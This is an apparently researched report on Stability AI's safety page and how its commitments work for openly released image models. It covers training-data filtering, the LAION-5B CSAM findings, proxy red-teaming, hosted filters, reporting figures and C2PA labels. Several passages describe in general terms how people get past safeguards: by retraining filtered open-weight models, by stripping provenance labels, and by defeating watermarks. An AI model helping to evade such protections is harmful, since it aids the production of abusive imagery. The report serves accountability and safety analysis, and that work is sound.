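# Stability AI's Safety Page and Its Commitments on Openly Released Models

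## What the safety page says and how it has changed

Stability AI is a London company that makes generative AI models, programs that produce images, video, sound or 3D objects from a user's instructions. Emad Mostaque and Cyrus Hodes founded it in 2019, according to Wikipedia's *Stability AI*. It is best known for Stable Diffusion, a series of models that make pictures from written descriptions. The company released version 1 on 22 August 2022, according to Cujobay's *Stable Diffusion AI Goes Public* (2022). Version 2 followed in November 2022 and Stable Diffusion XL in July 2023. Customers could use Stable Diffusion 3 on the company's servers from April 2024 and download a version of it from June. Version 3.5 came out in October 2024.

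Stable Diffusion is a series of open-weight image models. A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns words into pictures. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on a home computer, retrain it on other pictures and switch off any filter that came with it, and Stability AI sees none of this. The company also offers its models as a hosted service, which runs on its own servers and is available through an app or a programming interface (API). There it can check each request and each picture before delivering the result. Safeguards that depend on monitoring users therefore work only on the hosted service. Any protection for a downloaded copy has to be in the weights before they are downloaded, or in the licence.

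Stability AI sets out how it tries to keep its models safe under these conditions on a public web page headed "Stable Safety".

### The text in November 2026

In the copy of 10 November 2026, Stability AI's *Stable Safety* begins by saying that the company takes an "open-first and safety by design approach" with all its models, so that developers everywhere can use them as building blocks. "Safety by design" is an industry phrase for building in protections during development instead of adding them after problems occur. The page then refers readers to the company's annual transparency report. The line "Six key principles guide our work" follows, but no principles appear after it in the text. They may be in images or fold-out panels, which a text copy would miss.

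The talk of building blocks goes with an argument that the company has made at more length to regulators. In Stability AI's *Response to Draft Online Safety (Designated Internet Services) Standard* (2024), a submission to Australia's online safety regulator, it divided responsibility among those who train a model, those who distribute it and those who build applications on it, each of whom may have "limited visibility or control over downstream activity". The developer can clean the training data and test the model. The application provider can filter requests and label pictures. The five commitments on the Safety page follow much the same division:

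1. Stability AI releases its models as open code together with their parameters, so that researchers and authorities can "look under the hood".
2. It puts its "most capable models" under an "ethical use license" that forbids unlawful or exploitative use.
3. It filters the training data of those Stable Diffusion versions that it developed alone, to remove unsafe images before the model learns from them.
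4. It filters prompts and outputs in its hosted applications and APIs for content that breaks its terms of service.
5. It is implementing a standard called C2PA, which attaches cryptographically signed information about a file's origin, for content from its hosted services.

The fourth and fifth commitments apply only on the company's own servers. The third names only Stable Diffusion, not the company's video, audio or 3D models, and covers only versions "developed exclusively by Stability AI". That leaves out the first version, a joint release with research partners. The company's head of public policy told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that it had taken over exclusive development in 2022, and used the same qualification (Brooks, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*). The difference first showed in version 2. Fortune (2022) reported that NSFW ("not safe for work", meaning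 nude or sexual) pictures were harder to make with it because Stability AI had cleaned up the training data.

None of the five contains a number, a deadline or a definition of "unsafe". The company calls both its data filters and its hosted filters "robust" without saying what would count as robust, so an outsider could in principle find out whether the filters exist, but not whether they fit that description.

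The page gives more space to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including AI-generated CSAM, than to any other harm. Stability AI lists several partners in this area. It works with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house that passes reports of CSAM to the police, and it worked with Australia's eSafety Commissioner on a Safety by Design Toolkit. It is also a member of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that finds CSAM online and gets it removed. Membership gives it access to the IWF's hash list. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Stability AI joins IWF's mission to make internet a safer space* (2024) describes a hash as a digital fingerprint that identifies a picture of confirmed abuse. A company can compare uploads with the list without anyone having to look at the pictures. However, the method recognises only images that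 have already been catalogued, so it is little help against newly generated ones.

Two of the other ties are looser. The Tech Coalition is an alliance of technology companies that share knowledge about online child exploitation. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation is a charity that works to prevent it, but Stability AI does not date that partnership or describe what the two do together. The company's most demanding partnership is with two nonprofits, Thorn (which defends children from sexual abuse) and All Tech Is Human (which is concerned with technology and society). When it joined them, alongside companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI, Stability AI accepted a set of written principles and agreed to publish its progress every year.

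The page ends with an email address for reporting misuse and a form for appeals. Users can appeal if they think the company was wrong to warn them or suspend their account. Appeals therefore concern the hosted service, since people running downloaded weights have no account to suspend. The company also links to its privacy policy, its terms of use and its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which also binds people who host the code or weights themselves.

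### How old the wording is

The page has no date or revision list. Passages in a copy from May 2026 read the same as in November. The evidence for what the page said earlier is indirect and comes from other documents that share its sentences or link to it.

The five commitments are the oldest part of the page. In a letter to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, Stability AI (2023) already wrote of researchers who "look under the hood" and of an "ethical use license" against unlawful or exploitative use. The explanation that the company removes data "before it ever reaches the model" appears word for word in that letter. The passage on origin labels most closely matches Stability AI's *Implications of AI for the Creative Process*, a statement to the House of Representatives from the same month. Both include the hope of protecting human artists "from unfair mimicry or passing off". Brooks used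 the "hood" and "ethical use" phrases again in late 2023, in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*.

The wording has changed slightly over time. The May 2023 letter described the company as removing "potentially unsafe images" from the training data. Brooks's July testimony called them "unsafe images", and the page now describes the filters as "robust". The July testimony is also the first of these texts to link the hosted filters to both prompts and outputs and to the "platform terms of service", as the page does now.

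The matching wording suggests that someone drafted the commitments in mid-2023 or copied them from documents of that time. The page itself could be newer, since an editor could have pasted old testimony into it a year later. Some of the text is out of date. In May 2023 the company wrote that it was "implementing" content authenticity standards, and it still said so in November 2026, more than a year after describing the labels in its transparency report as a working part of its API. In 2023 the "ethical use license" meant the Open Responsible AI License, which the Safety page does not name.

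The earliest trace of the page is the Thorn announcement of April 2024, in which Stability AI sent readers to "Stable Safety" for more information. That suggests a page of this name existed by then, although the post is undated and the company could have changed the link afterwards. The model cards for Stable Diffusion 3.5, the information sheets that accompany the download, also point to the Safety page.

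The partnerships mentioned on the page show the earliest that some of its lines could have been written. The sentence about Thorn dates from April 2024 at the earliest, and the one about the IWF from July 2024, when the IWF announced the membership. The reference to the annual transparency report, at least in its present form, must date from 2025 or later. The most recent line that can be dated is the one about the Tech Coalition. Stability AI announced that membership on 11 February 2026 (Kim, 2026, *Stability AI Joins Tech Coalition to Combat Child Exploitation*), so it must have edited the page around then or later.

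Before becoming a full member of the Tech Coalition, Stability AI took part in Pathways, the coalition's free programme that gives companies expert advice on child safety. The company's transparency report gives the start date as July 2024, but its membership announcement gives it as 2025. Stability AI may have joined in 2024 and done most of the work in 2025, which would explain the difference, but neither document mentions this.

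Stability AI has changed more than the commitments on its Safety page have. In 2023 it described its goal as making basic AI technology "accessible to all". In August 2026, at the time of a $76 million investment round, Stability AI (2026) called itself "the leader in purpose-built AI products for professional creatives". Kitson (2026) reported in *Sony, Universal and Warner invest in Stability AI* that three large music companies led the round. As of December 2026, Stability AI's home page describes the company as an "enterprise-ready creative partner". The menu still includes the Safety page, and that page's opening statement still includes the term "open-first".

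### The child safety page and the transparency report

The pledge with Thorn has its own page, and the promises there are more definite. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* sets out nine principles and twenty "mitigations", grouped under develop, deploy and maintain. Under "develop", for example, the company promises to keep depictions of children separate from adult sexual content in its training data, because some models can combine the two into abuse images even if their training data contained none. It also promises to do red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output. Under "deploy", it promises to include a child safety section in its model cards. All the signatories share much of the wording, and Thorn reprints the same principles in its own reports.

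On its child safety page, Stability AI promises origin information by default "in any image or video that our models output", but on its Safety page it makes the equivalent commitment only for hosted services. The narrower commitment matches what the company reported in 2025, when it acknowledged that its openly released models do not add such information.

That acknowledgement comes from the Annual Integrity Transparency Report, the first of the yearly reports the company had agreed to publish. It covers the image, video, audio and 3D models, but not the language models, from April 2024 to April 2025. The company describes how it selects data, tests models, moderates its API and reports to NCMEC. Of the four metrics it gives for the period, one is a count of 13 reports to NCMEC, and the other three are each either 0% or 100%. The report has no publication date. It appears on Stability AI's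 *News* page between the launch of Stable Audio 2.5 and an announcement about Amazon's cloud, and search engines had indexed it by 17 September 2025, so the company probably published it in early or mid-September.

Nobody outside Stability AI has checked its account. Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* records that Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended quarterly reports; some signatories agreed, while Stability AI and several larger companies chose annual ones. For Thorn's own annual review, companies could answer a survey or link to something they had already published. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) lists Stability AI among those that supplied a link and notes that Thorn did not audit or confirm any company's account.

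Because of this choice, the chapters on training data, stress-testing and provenance have no entry for Stability AI. Companies that answered the survey could also let Thorn compare their actions with their promises, and the results appear under the heading "Not Yet Implemented". For example, the film-effects company Metaphysic is listed there as not yet doing consistent red teaming.

On the first report's schedule, a second report covering April 2025 to April 2026 would have been due around September 2026. Web searches in early December 2026 found none, though they can miss pages that few others link to.

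### Outside scores

Stability AI has also made safety pledges to governments, though these pledges do not appear in the Safety page's text. It joined the White House's voluntary AI commitments in September 2023 and a British statement on child sexual abuse and AI the same year. In early 2024 it announced that it was joining the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a government-run research group.

The most detailed outside score of the company is based on the White House commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in 16 companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on about three quarters and settled the rest in discussion. Stability AI scored 11 out of 30 (36.7%), against an average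 of 53%. Four other companies got the same score, and only Apple scored lower.

A missing point means that the researchers found no adequate public document, and a company may do things that it does not publish. Stability AI's zero for the security of model weights needs particular care. Ten other companies also got zero, and the commitment concerns proprietary and unreleased weights, which Stability AI has fewer of because it gives most of its models away. It did better on origin labels and watermarks than its rank suggests, earning three of the four points, judging by the average that Wang and colleagues give. Fourteen companies got full marks there, but many of them only because they make no images or sound.

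The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, is broader and measures how much a developer discloses about its data, its model and the model's use, on 100 indicators. In the first edition, published in October 2023, Stability AI was one of four companies well above the average of 37 points. Developers of open models generally did well because they revealed more about how they had built them. Both this result and the White House score predate the company's transparency report. In August 2024, Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families, rated Stable Diffusion "high" risk, but its *AI Risk Assessment* (2024) covers the product, not the company's disclosures.

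The latest edition of the index has no score for Stability AI. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 companies on a revised set of indicators. Midjourney, the only image specialist among them, scored 14 out of 100.

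## Filtering training data and testing models before release

Of the technical safeguards on Stability AI's Safety page, only filtering the training data affects every downloaded copy of a model. Testing before release lets the company check whether the filtering worked.

### From web pages to training set

An image model learns from pictures paired with captions, and developers gather most of these from the web. In its transparency report, Stability AI says its data comes from the public internet, outside partners, and synthetic data its own researchers generate. It also says it does not collect data from adult websites or the dark web. Excluding those sources is an easy first step, but ordinary blogs and social networks also contain plenty of sexual imagery.

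The next step is an NSFW classifier, a trained model that gives each picture a score, typically between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be sexual. The developer picks a threshold and discards every picture that scores higher. A threshold of 0.9 removes only the pictures that the classifier rates as near-certain, and leaves in a good deal of nudity. A threshold of 0.1 removes most of the nudity, along with some beach photographs, medical illustrations and classical paintings. Stability AI uses both in-house and open-source classifiers, but its report gives neither thresholds nor error rates.

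Hash lists catch only abuse images that a hotline has already catalogued. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies of a file. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, is based on how the picture looks, so it also matches copies that someone has resized or compressed. The hash list described in the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* has more than three million verified entries.

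Even a perfect hash list would not stop a model from generating child sexual abuse material by combining what it learned from adult pornography with what it learned from ordinary photographs of children. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that a developer has to remove sexual content, images of children, or both from the training data.

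Stability AI's NSFW classifiers detect sexual content. The company promised to separate this content from images of children but reports no figure for how well it does so. The film-effects company Metaphysic, which made the same promise, told Portnoff and Simpson that its sexual-content detector was around 95% accurate and that its age-estimation tools generally performed worse.

### Version 1 and the LAION-5B finding

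The developers of Stable Diffusion's first version trained it on parts of LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion web links with captions. LAION, a German nonprofit, compiled the list with funding from Stability AI. The list contains no pictures, so anyone training on it has to download them from the original websites. LAION had run its own safety classifier over the entries and marked those it rated unsafe.

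In December 2023, Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported that the list included links to known CSAM. Thiel was chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse. American law does not allow most institutions to view such material even for research, so his team worked without looking at it. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) describes the procedure:

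1. The team took the entries that LAION's classifier had marked as unsafe and sent their links to PhotoDNA.
2. It passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully view and verify such images.
3. It then searched the dataset for close neighbours of the verified images, since pictures of the same victims tended to cluster together.

The team examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). It found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside parties validated 1,008 of them. The suspected images make up about one in 1.8 million of the list's 5.85 billion entries. Thiel called the count a significant underestimate. Many links no longer worked, hash lists are incomplete, and the team relied on a classifier of limited accuracy to choose which entries to examine.

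The finding establishes that the abuse images were in the dataset, but their effect on what the models could do is less certain. Thiel thought they probably had some influence beyond the model's ability to combine sexual content with children. He worried most about images that appeared repeatedly, because repetition makes a model more likely to reproduce a particular victim's likeness.

Stability AI replied that the study covered all of LAION-5B, while it had trained its own models on "a filtered subset" and then adjusted them further. The company did not answer when The Register asked whether it had known about the material and whether any of it was in that subset. It told 404 Media that it hosts only versions with filters "on its API", and that these filters keep unsafe content from reaching the models. This is confusing because the Safety page says a different safeguard, filtering the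 training data, does that.

The company also pointed out that it had not released version 1.5, which Thiel singled out as the most popular model for explicit images. Runway, a startup that had collaborated on Stable Diffusion, released that version in October 2022. Stability AI told The Register that it had disagreed with that decision. This is the history behind the phrase "developed exclusively by Stability AI" on the Safety page.

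The qualification is accurate, but it excludes the model that matters most for child safety. In a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), Thorn called version 1.5 "a uniquely high risk" because its training data contained CSAM and because its developers had trained it on sexual images of adults alongside harmless images of children. Models built on it were still the most popular way to produce AI-generated CSAM in the dark-web communities that Thorn describes.

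LAION took its datasets down when the study came out and later put a cleaned version online. These steps help developers who train new models, but they do not change the copies of version 1.5 already on people's computers. "We can't take that back," Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian centre says in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023).

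### The stricter filter in version 2

Stability AI had changed its approach a year before the Stanford study. For version 2, released in November 2022, it again used LAION-5B but removed pictures with high scores from LAION's NSFW classifier. Users noticed the change at once, and many disliked it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Reddit user who wrote that people had "abandoned" the model "because it can not generate any NSFW content". That was an exaggeration, since Creţu and colleagues cite later studies that still got sexually explicit images out of version 2. Other users complained that the model was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists, which have little to do with nudity.

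Stable Diffusion XL followed in July 2023. Based on how people used the model, Kamachee and colleagues believe that Stability AI went back to training on sexual content for this version. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit also allege that the company relaxed its filtering. The technical report for XL gives no details of sexual content in the training data. The Safety page's promise of "robust filters" covers XL.

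### The company's scans and stress tests

Stability AI reports that, in the year to April 2025, it checked "a subset of our current training data" against hash lists from Thorn and the Internet Watch Foundation and found no CSAM. The company does not give the subset's size or explain how it chose the data, so the result is hard to interpret.

If the company had scanned one million pictures drawn at random from a dataset as contaminated as LAION-5B, with one suspected abuse image in every 1.8 million, it would have found about 0.55 such images on average and would have had about a 58% chance of finding none. To have a 95% chance of at least one match, it would have needed to scan about 5.4 million pictures, even with hash lists that recognised every abuse image. A clean scan of one million pictures would therefore be almost no evidence that the data was cleaner than LAION-5B, while a clean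 scan of several hundred million would be good evidence.

Other companies gave somewhat more detail. Metaphysic told Portnoff and Simpson that it had audited all of its datasets, though these contain only material that film studios supply. Google reported that in 2025 it had found "a number of instances" of CSAM while preparing training data and had passed them to NCMEC. A company that searches web data thoroughly can evidently expect to find some, so Google may have reported instances when Stability AI reported none because Google searched more thoroughly.

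Stability AI also reports that it stress-tested all of its models for the ability to produce child abuse imagery and found problems in none. Instead of asking for such imagery, its testers used prompts for adult nudity and sexual activity as an indicator. There is a good legal reason to test this way. Meta explained to Portnoff and Simpson that US federal law forbids creating child sexual abuse material, or trying to, even to test a safety system.

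The indicator makes sense because models combine concepts they have learned, and a model that cannot draw naked adults probably lacks one of the two concepts needed to produce sexual images of children. But the company does not explain what counted as a problem. The 0% could mean that none of the models produced sexual images of adults, which would be impressive, or that some did and the testers did not consider this a child-safety problem. The company also retrains a model when testers find a harmful capability, and it is unclear whether the figure describes the models before or after retraining. Nor does the company report how many models or prompts it tested. Google, by comparison, reported more than 19,000 adversarial prompts for child safety and over 700,000 evaluated responses in 2024.

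In a more direct test before Stable Diffusion 3's release, the Online CSEA Covert Intelligence Team, a British police unit working with Stability AI, tried to make the model generate CSAM and could not. This is the strongest item in the report because outside specialists tested for the actual harm instead of a stand-in. However, the test covered only one model, and the company mentions no such test of version 3.5, which it released later in the same reporting period. The company also does not say how long the police tried or whether they tested only the model as supplied.

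Prompting an open-weight model shows only what it does as released. People who download it can train it further, so a developer who wants to know the real risk has to test what the model can do after such changes. Kamachee and colleagues looked for tests of this kind in the technical reports of ten popular open-weight video models, including Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion and Stable Virtual Camera, and found none. The reports for the two Stability AI models did not mention filtering sexual content or testing for it. The company may have done both without writing about it, but it did not reply when the researchers asked.

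### How people used each version

The three generations of Stable Diffusion form an accidental experiment in filtering. The first was lightly filtered, the second was strictly filtered, and users again found the third suitable for sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues compared them on Civitai, a website where people share pictures and customised models. They searched for pictures using three sexual terms and added up the results for each version. They also compared the number of customised models tagged NSFW with the number without that tag.

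| Version | Hits for sexual content | NSFW-tagged models | NSFW models per ordinary model | Ordinary models (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 179,345 or more | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
| 2.x | 128 | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| XL | 300,000 or more | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 |

Judging by search hits on Civitai, version 1.x had at least 1,400 times as much sexual content as version 2.x, and XL had at least 2,300 times as much as 2.x. The true gaps are probably larger because Civitai stops counting at 100,000 results per search. This cap also makes it impossible to tell from these figures how far XL exceeded 1.x.

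These ratios overstate the effect of filtering, because hardly anyone used version 2 for anything. Version 1.x had 199 times as many customised NSFW models as version 2.x, but it also had about 81 times as many ordinary ones. Relative to the number of ordinary models, version 1.x therefore had about 2.5 times as many NSFW models (0.49 divided by 0.20). For XL the corresponding factor is about 3.5.

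The smaller numbers probably understate the effect. Some people avoided version 2 because it was bad at nudity, so its unpopularity was partly a result of the filter. But version 2 also had a different text encoder, the component that interprets the user's words, and its weakness with celebrities and artists put people off too. The effect of filtering on use is therefore between a factor of 2.5 and a factor in the thousands, and this data cannot narrow the range much further.

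A laboratory experiment avoids the problem of popularity. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image model several times with different shares of unsafe pictures in the data. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, nine tenths of them designed to elicit unsafe images, including violence and self-harm. The share of unsafe results rose from 16.6% with no unsafe training pictures to 25.5% when such pictures made up 5% of the data. Nudity was among the categories most affected, rising from 2.7% to 5.1% of all results. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality.

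Filtering works, but it left about two thirds of the unsafe results in place. The researchers traced part of the remainder to the text encoder, which had learned from separate, unfiltered web data. They also found that training the fully filtered model further on about 3,000 attractive, harmless pictures raised its unsafe results from 16.6% to 25.3%.

The evidence about Stability AI's video model is mixed. Kamachee and colleagues count Stable Video Diffusion among four open-weight models that people use disproportionately for sexual content. On Reddit, it accounted for 45.51% of the search hits in three NSFW forums, the highest share of the ten models, compared with 23.95% in three general forums. On Civitai and an archive of Civitai's models, its share was slightly lower among NSFW hits (7.81%) than among the rest (8.80%). Search hits count mentions, some of which may be complaints about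 the model. The Safety page's filtering promise does not cover video models.

### Filtering out children instead

Creţu and colleagues studied the other way of keeping the two ingredients apart, removing pictures of children from the training data. They compared more than 20 automatic methods for detecting children in captioned pictures. The best method detected 93.9% of the pictures with children but wrongly flagged 35% of those without.

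A detector that finds 94% of the pictures of children still misses many in a large dataset. The researchers used a public collection of 2,267,817 pictures, of which an estimated 160,600 show children. The detector misses 6.1% of those, or about 9,800. In a larger collection of 34.3 million pictures, the same method found only 87.3% of the pictures of children and missed about 519,000. Even at the higher rate, it would miss more than four million in a dataset of one billion pictures with the same proportion of children as the first collection.

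To find out whether the images of children that filtering missed matter, the researchers trained models on filtered and unfiltered versions of both collections. They could not lawfully or ethically test for CSAM, so they tested for pictures of a child wearing glasses, a harmless substitute that also combines two ideas. Human raters judged the results. The filtered models were still highly likely to produce such a picture within 12 attempts, although the children looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered models. Further training removed most of this protection, and it could enable even a model whose original training data contained no children to generate pictures of them. The researchers conclude that filtering children offers "limited protection to closed-weight models and no protection to open-weight models". Filtering also had side effects, such as making it harder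 to generate a picture of a playground.

The experiment does not test Stability AI's own filters, which remove sexual content, and glasses are much simpler to draw than a sexual act. But the result about further training applies to any filter on an open-weight model, because someone with suitable pictures can train the model to produce what the developer left out.

### Casual and determined users

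Kamachee and colleagues accept this and still recommend filtering. They looked at what large numbers of people actually do, while the other researchers measured what a person willing to make an effort can achieve. Many of those who make sexual images of others without consent are teenagers with little technical skill, and an extra obstacle may be enough to stop them. Kamachee and colleagues compare this with online piracy, where hiding links to pirated films increased legal sales by 11 to 14% even though anyone persistent could still find the films.

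The comparison has a weakness for open weights, because the extra work has to be done only once. A skilled user can retrain a filtered model and upload the result, which others can then use without that skill. Whether the obstacle lasts then depends on websites such as Civitai removing these models, which Stability AI does not control.

Few people seem to have done this with version 2. They had an easier option in version 1.5, which was free, familiar and already good at what they wanted. That makes version 2's record a poor guide to how a filtered model would fare without an unfiltered rival. It also suggests that filtering is most useful in the first open model with a new ability, when there is no older one to go back to.

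## Filters and origin labels on hosted services

Stability AI can check requests only on its own servers. Its *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* and articles on its help site describe how it does so.

### One request from prompt to report

When a customer uploads a photograph and types an instruction for changing it, a text filter checks the instruction for violations of the Acceptable Use Policy. The service compares the photograph with Thorn's hash database of known CSAM and rejects it if there is a match. Because hash matching detects only catalogued images, an NSFW classifier also checks the photograph. If the classifier flags it, the service generates nothing.

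If the request passes, the model produces a picture, which the service also checks because a harmless prompt can still lead to a nude image. Stability AI tells customers that its filter either blurs a flagged picture or prevents its generation. The company acknowledges that the filter sometimes flags harmless pictures but gives no error rate. It does not charge for blurred pictures.

In-house and external moderators then review the flagged prompts and images. They also review a sample of unflagged content, which can reveal what the filters miss. For example, if they found two violations in 10,000 unflagged requests, the filters would be missing roughly 200 per million. Stability AI reports neither the sample size nor the results, though these would be better evidence of whether the filters are "robust" than anything it now publishes.

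A user who breaks the rules may get a warning or lose their account. Stability AI explains its decision in writing, and the user can appeal. If moderators find CSAM, the company also reports it to NCMEC's CyberTipline. When the customer is a business with its own app, Stability AI may not know who typed the prompt, so its API lets businesses attach an identifier to each request and trace misuse to one of their own users.

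Some business customers can have the filters switched off. Under the procedure in Stability AI's *Custom Safeguards / Request to Disable Default Safeguards*, a customer describes its own moderation, supplies evidence that it works, such as a demonstration or case study, and signs an agreement accepting responsibility. The option has existed since at least June 2024, when Lopez referred customers to it in *Understanding Content Filtering and Safeguards at Stability AI*. It can be reasonable, since a general-purpose filter may block legitimate work that a specialist firm is better placed to judge. But the Safety page's commitment to filter prompts and outputs "in our hosted applications and APIs" mentions no exception. The company does not publish how many customers have had the filters disabled, or whether the check for known CSAM stays on for them.

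### The 13 reports to NCMEC

Between April 2024 and April 2025, Stability AI sent 13 reports to NCMEC and received no user reports of model violations related to child sexual abuse or exploitation material. The company says it may file several reports about one user who tries to upload more than one image, so the 13 reports may concern fewer than 13 people. This also suggests that at least some of the reports were about uploads rather than images the models generated, but the company gives no breakdown.

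Other companies' figures for roughly the same period, which Portnoff and Simpson collected for Thorn, show how much such counts depend on what a company does and what it chooses to report.

| Company | Violating prompts detected | User reports | Reports to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability AI | not published | 0 | 13 |
| Civitai | 338,292 | 13,156 | 191 |
| Invoke | 3,302 | 0 | 3,302 |
| Anthropic | not published | not published | 859 |

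Invoke, which runs an image-generation service, reported every violating prompt it detected. Civitai reported only generated images that a moderator had confirmed as CSAM, which came to about one report for every 1,800 violating prompts. Anthropic's models made no images in this period, and its reports concern abuse images that people uploaded. Stability AI's 13 reports could therefore reflect a handful of attempts to misuse its service or many thousands. The company does not say how many requests it handled, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

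A low count can also mean that a company is not looking very hard. NCMEC's *2023 CyberTipline Reports by Electronic Service Providers (ESP)* (2024) explains that American companies must report apparent CSAM when they become aware of it but need not search for it. Stability AI does not appear on that year's list, although it was already describing its hosted filters to the Senate. OpenAI filed 329 reports in 2023. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives a count of 126,597 for the first half of 2026. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* gives 15,079 for the same six months, of which 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier for images that were not yet on any list. Both companies probably have far more users than Stability AI, so the totals don't show whose service is safer. But a small company could also publish a breakdown like Anthropic's.

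Stability AI promises on its child safety page to use NCMEC's "Generative AI" annotation when it files reports, but even a breakdown of reports by that label can mislead. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that companies use the label for very different things, including generated images, text prompts and attempts to upload known abuse images. Amazon used it about 380,000 times in the first half of 2025 for suspected matches in its training data. None of those reports involved AI-generated material, but newspapers and senators took them as evidence of large amounts of it.

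A lack of user reports is even less informative. On Civitai, people browse one another's pictures and models, so a stranger may find something illegal and report it. A picture made through an API usually goes only to the person who requested it, and someone trying to make abuse images has no reason to report the attempt.

Tech Coalition, an industry group, recommends in *Transparency reporting for generative AI* (2026) that all companies publish the number of user accounts they acted against. It suggests that AI companies also consider publishing counts of rejected prompts and data on appeals. Stability AI publishes none of these, but the coalition links to the company's child safety page as an example of "robust" reporting.

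None of these figures covers downloaded models, because the company cannot see what people do with them. Invoke has the same limitation, since it collects no data from the free version of its software that people run themselves. All 3,302 of its reports came from its hosted service, and Invoke told Portnoff and Simpson that it had not expected so many attempts on a commercial service. Since people try this even on a service that a company can monitor, they presumably also try it on copies they run themselves. A fall in Stability AI's count could mean that offenders had moved to downloaded models.

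### What a signed label can prove

The second safeguard on the hosted service is a C2PA label attached to images, videos and some audio files from the API. The label identifies each file as the product of a generative AI tool and gives the name and version of the model.

The label is a block of data inside the file, called a manifest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the mechanism. The software that makes the picture writes its statements into the manifest and ties them to the picture cryptographically, typically with a hash of the file's contents. It then signs the manifest with a secret key and adds a certificate identifying the signer. A social network that receives the file can use the certificate to check that the signature is Stability AI's and that nobody has altered the picture or the label since. The network cannot check whether the signer's statements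 were true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) describes C2PA as providing "provenance signals, not proof of authenticity".

Ordinary handling easily removes the label. A screenshot creates a new file without the manifest. Re-saving a picture in a program that does not support C2PA can also remove it, and social networks routinely strip such data from uploads, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026). A network could still read the label when the file arrives, as Stability AI hopes on its Safety page, but only if the label has not already been removed.

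A picture without a label could therefore be either a photograph or a generated image that someone has re-saved. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that, to discourage people from removing labels, platforms would have to treat unlabelled pictures as suspect. That would be fair only if genuine photographs carried labels too.

### Watermarks in the pixels

An invisible watermark changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice, in a pattern that a detector can recognise. Because the signal is in the picture itself, it can survive a screenshot. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* lists detection rates above 99% after common edits for Google's SynthID-Image. For Stable Signature, which Meta helped develop, the listed rate is above 90% even after cropping removes 90% of the picture. The paper also warns that no watermark is secure against a determined attacker with full access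 to the system, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model has.

DreamStudio, Stability AI's own web app, had an invisible watermark, according to *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025). The study tested 50 widely used image generators by making at least two pictures with each, usually one of "a PhD student" and one fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, examining the files with detection tools, and reading each service's documentation. Only 19 of the 50 (38%), including DreamStudio, had some machine-readable mark.

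The researchers do not list a C2PA label for DreamStudio, although Stability AI reports that it was labelling API output around the same time. The app may have worked differently from the API. The researchers also warn that some services had no download button, and saving pictures another way may have lost their metadata. Still, the Safety page's commitment covers "hosted services" in general, and their study is the only outside test of that commitment among those discussed here.

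DreamStudio's watermark came from an open-source library that Stability AI also included in the code for some of its downloadable models. Rijsbosch and colleagues checked for the mark in pictures they generated with Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and XL on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and found none. The mark evidently depended on the software around the model, not on the weights, so anyone who ran the weights with different software could leave it out, perhaps without knowing it existed.

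### The promise to label every output

Stability AI describes its labelling in three places, and the scope differs each time.

| Text | What the company writes | Openly released models |
|---|---|---|
| Safety page | It is "implementing" C2PA for content from its hosted services | Not covered |
| Child safety page | It will include provenance "by default in any image or video that our models output" | Covered, on a plain reading |
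| Transparency report | It labels API output, and labelling of other output needs "further work" | No labels |

Stability AI also makes a weaker version of the promise in the general principles on its child safety page, where it commits only to "considering" invisible watermarks "as technically feasible". The promise to label by default has no such condition and appears in a separate list of specific measures, introduced with "We will". By the company's own account, it has not kept that promise for the models that people download.

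The explanation in the transparency report is only partial. Stability AI writes that watermarks other than C2PA made its pictures worse, but not which ones it tried or how much quality they lost. DreamStudio used such a watermark anyway. The objection does not apply to C2PA, which leaves the pixels unchanged but relies on a signature made with a secret key. If the company released that key with the weights, anyone could sign any picture as Stability AI, and the signature would no longer prove anything.

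An unsigned label would avoid that problem. Invoke told Portnoff and Simpson that every image made with its software, including the free version that people run themselves, contains a description of how it was made. Stability AI could add a similar label through the code it publishes, though users could remove the label or choose other software.

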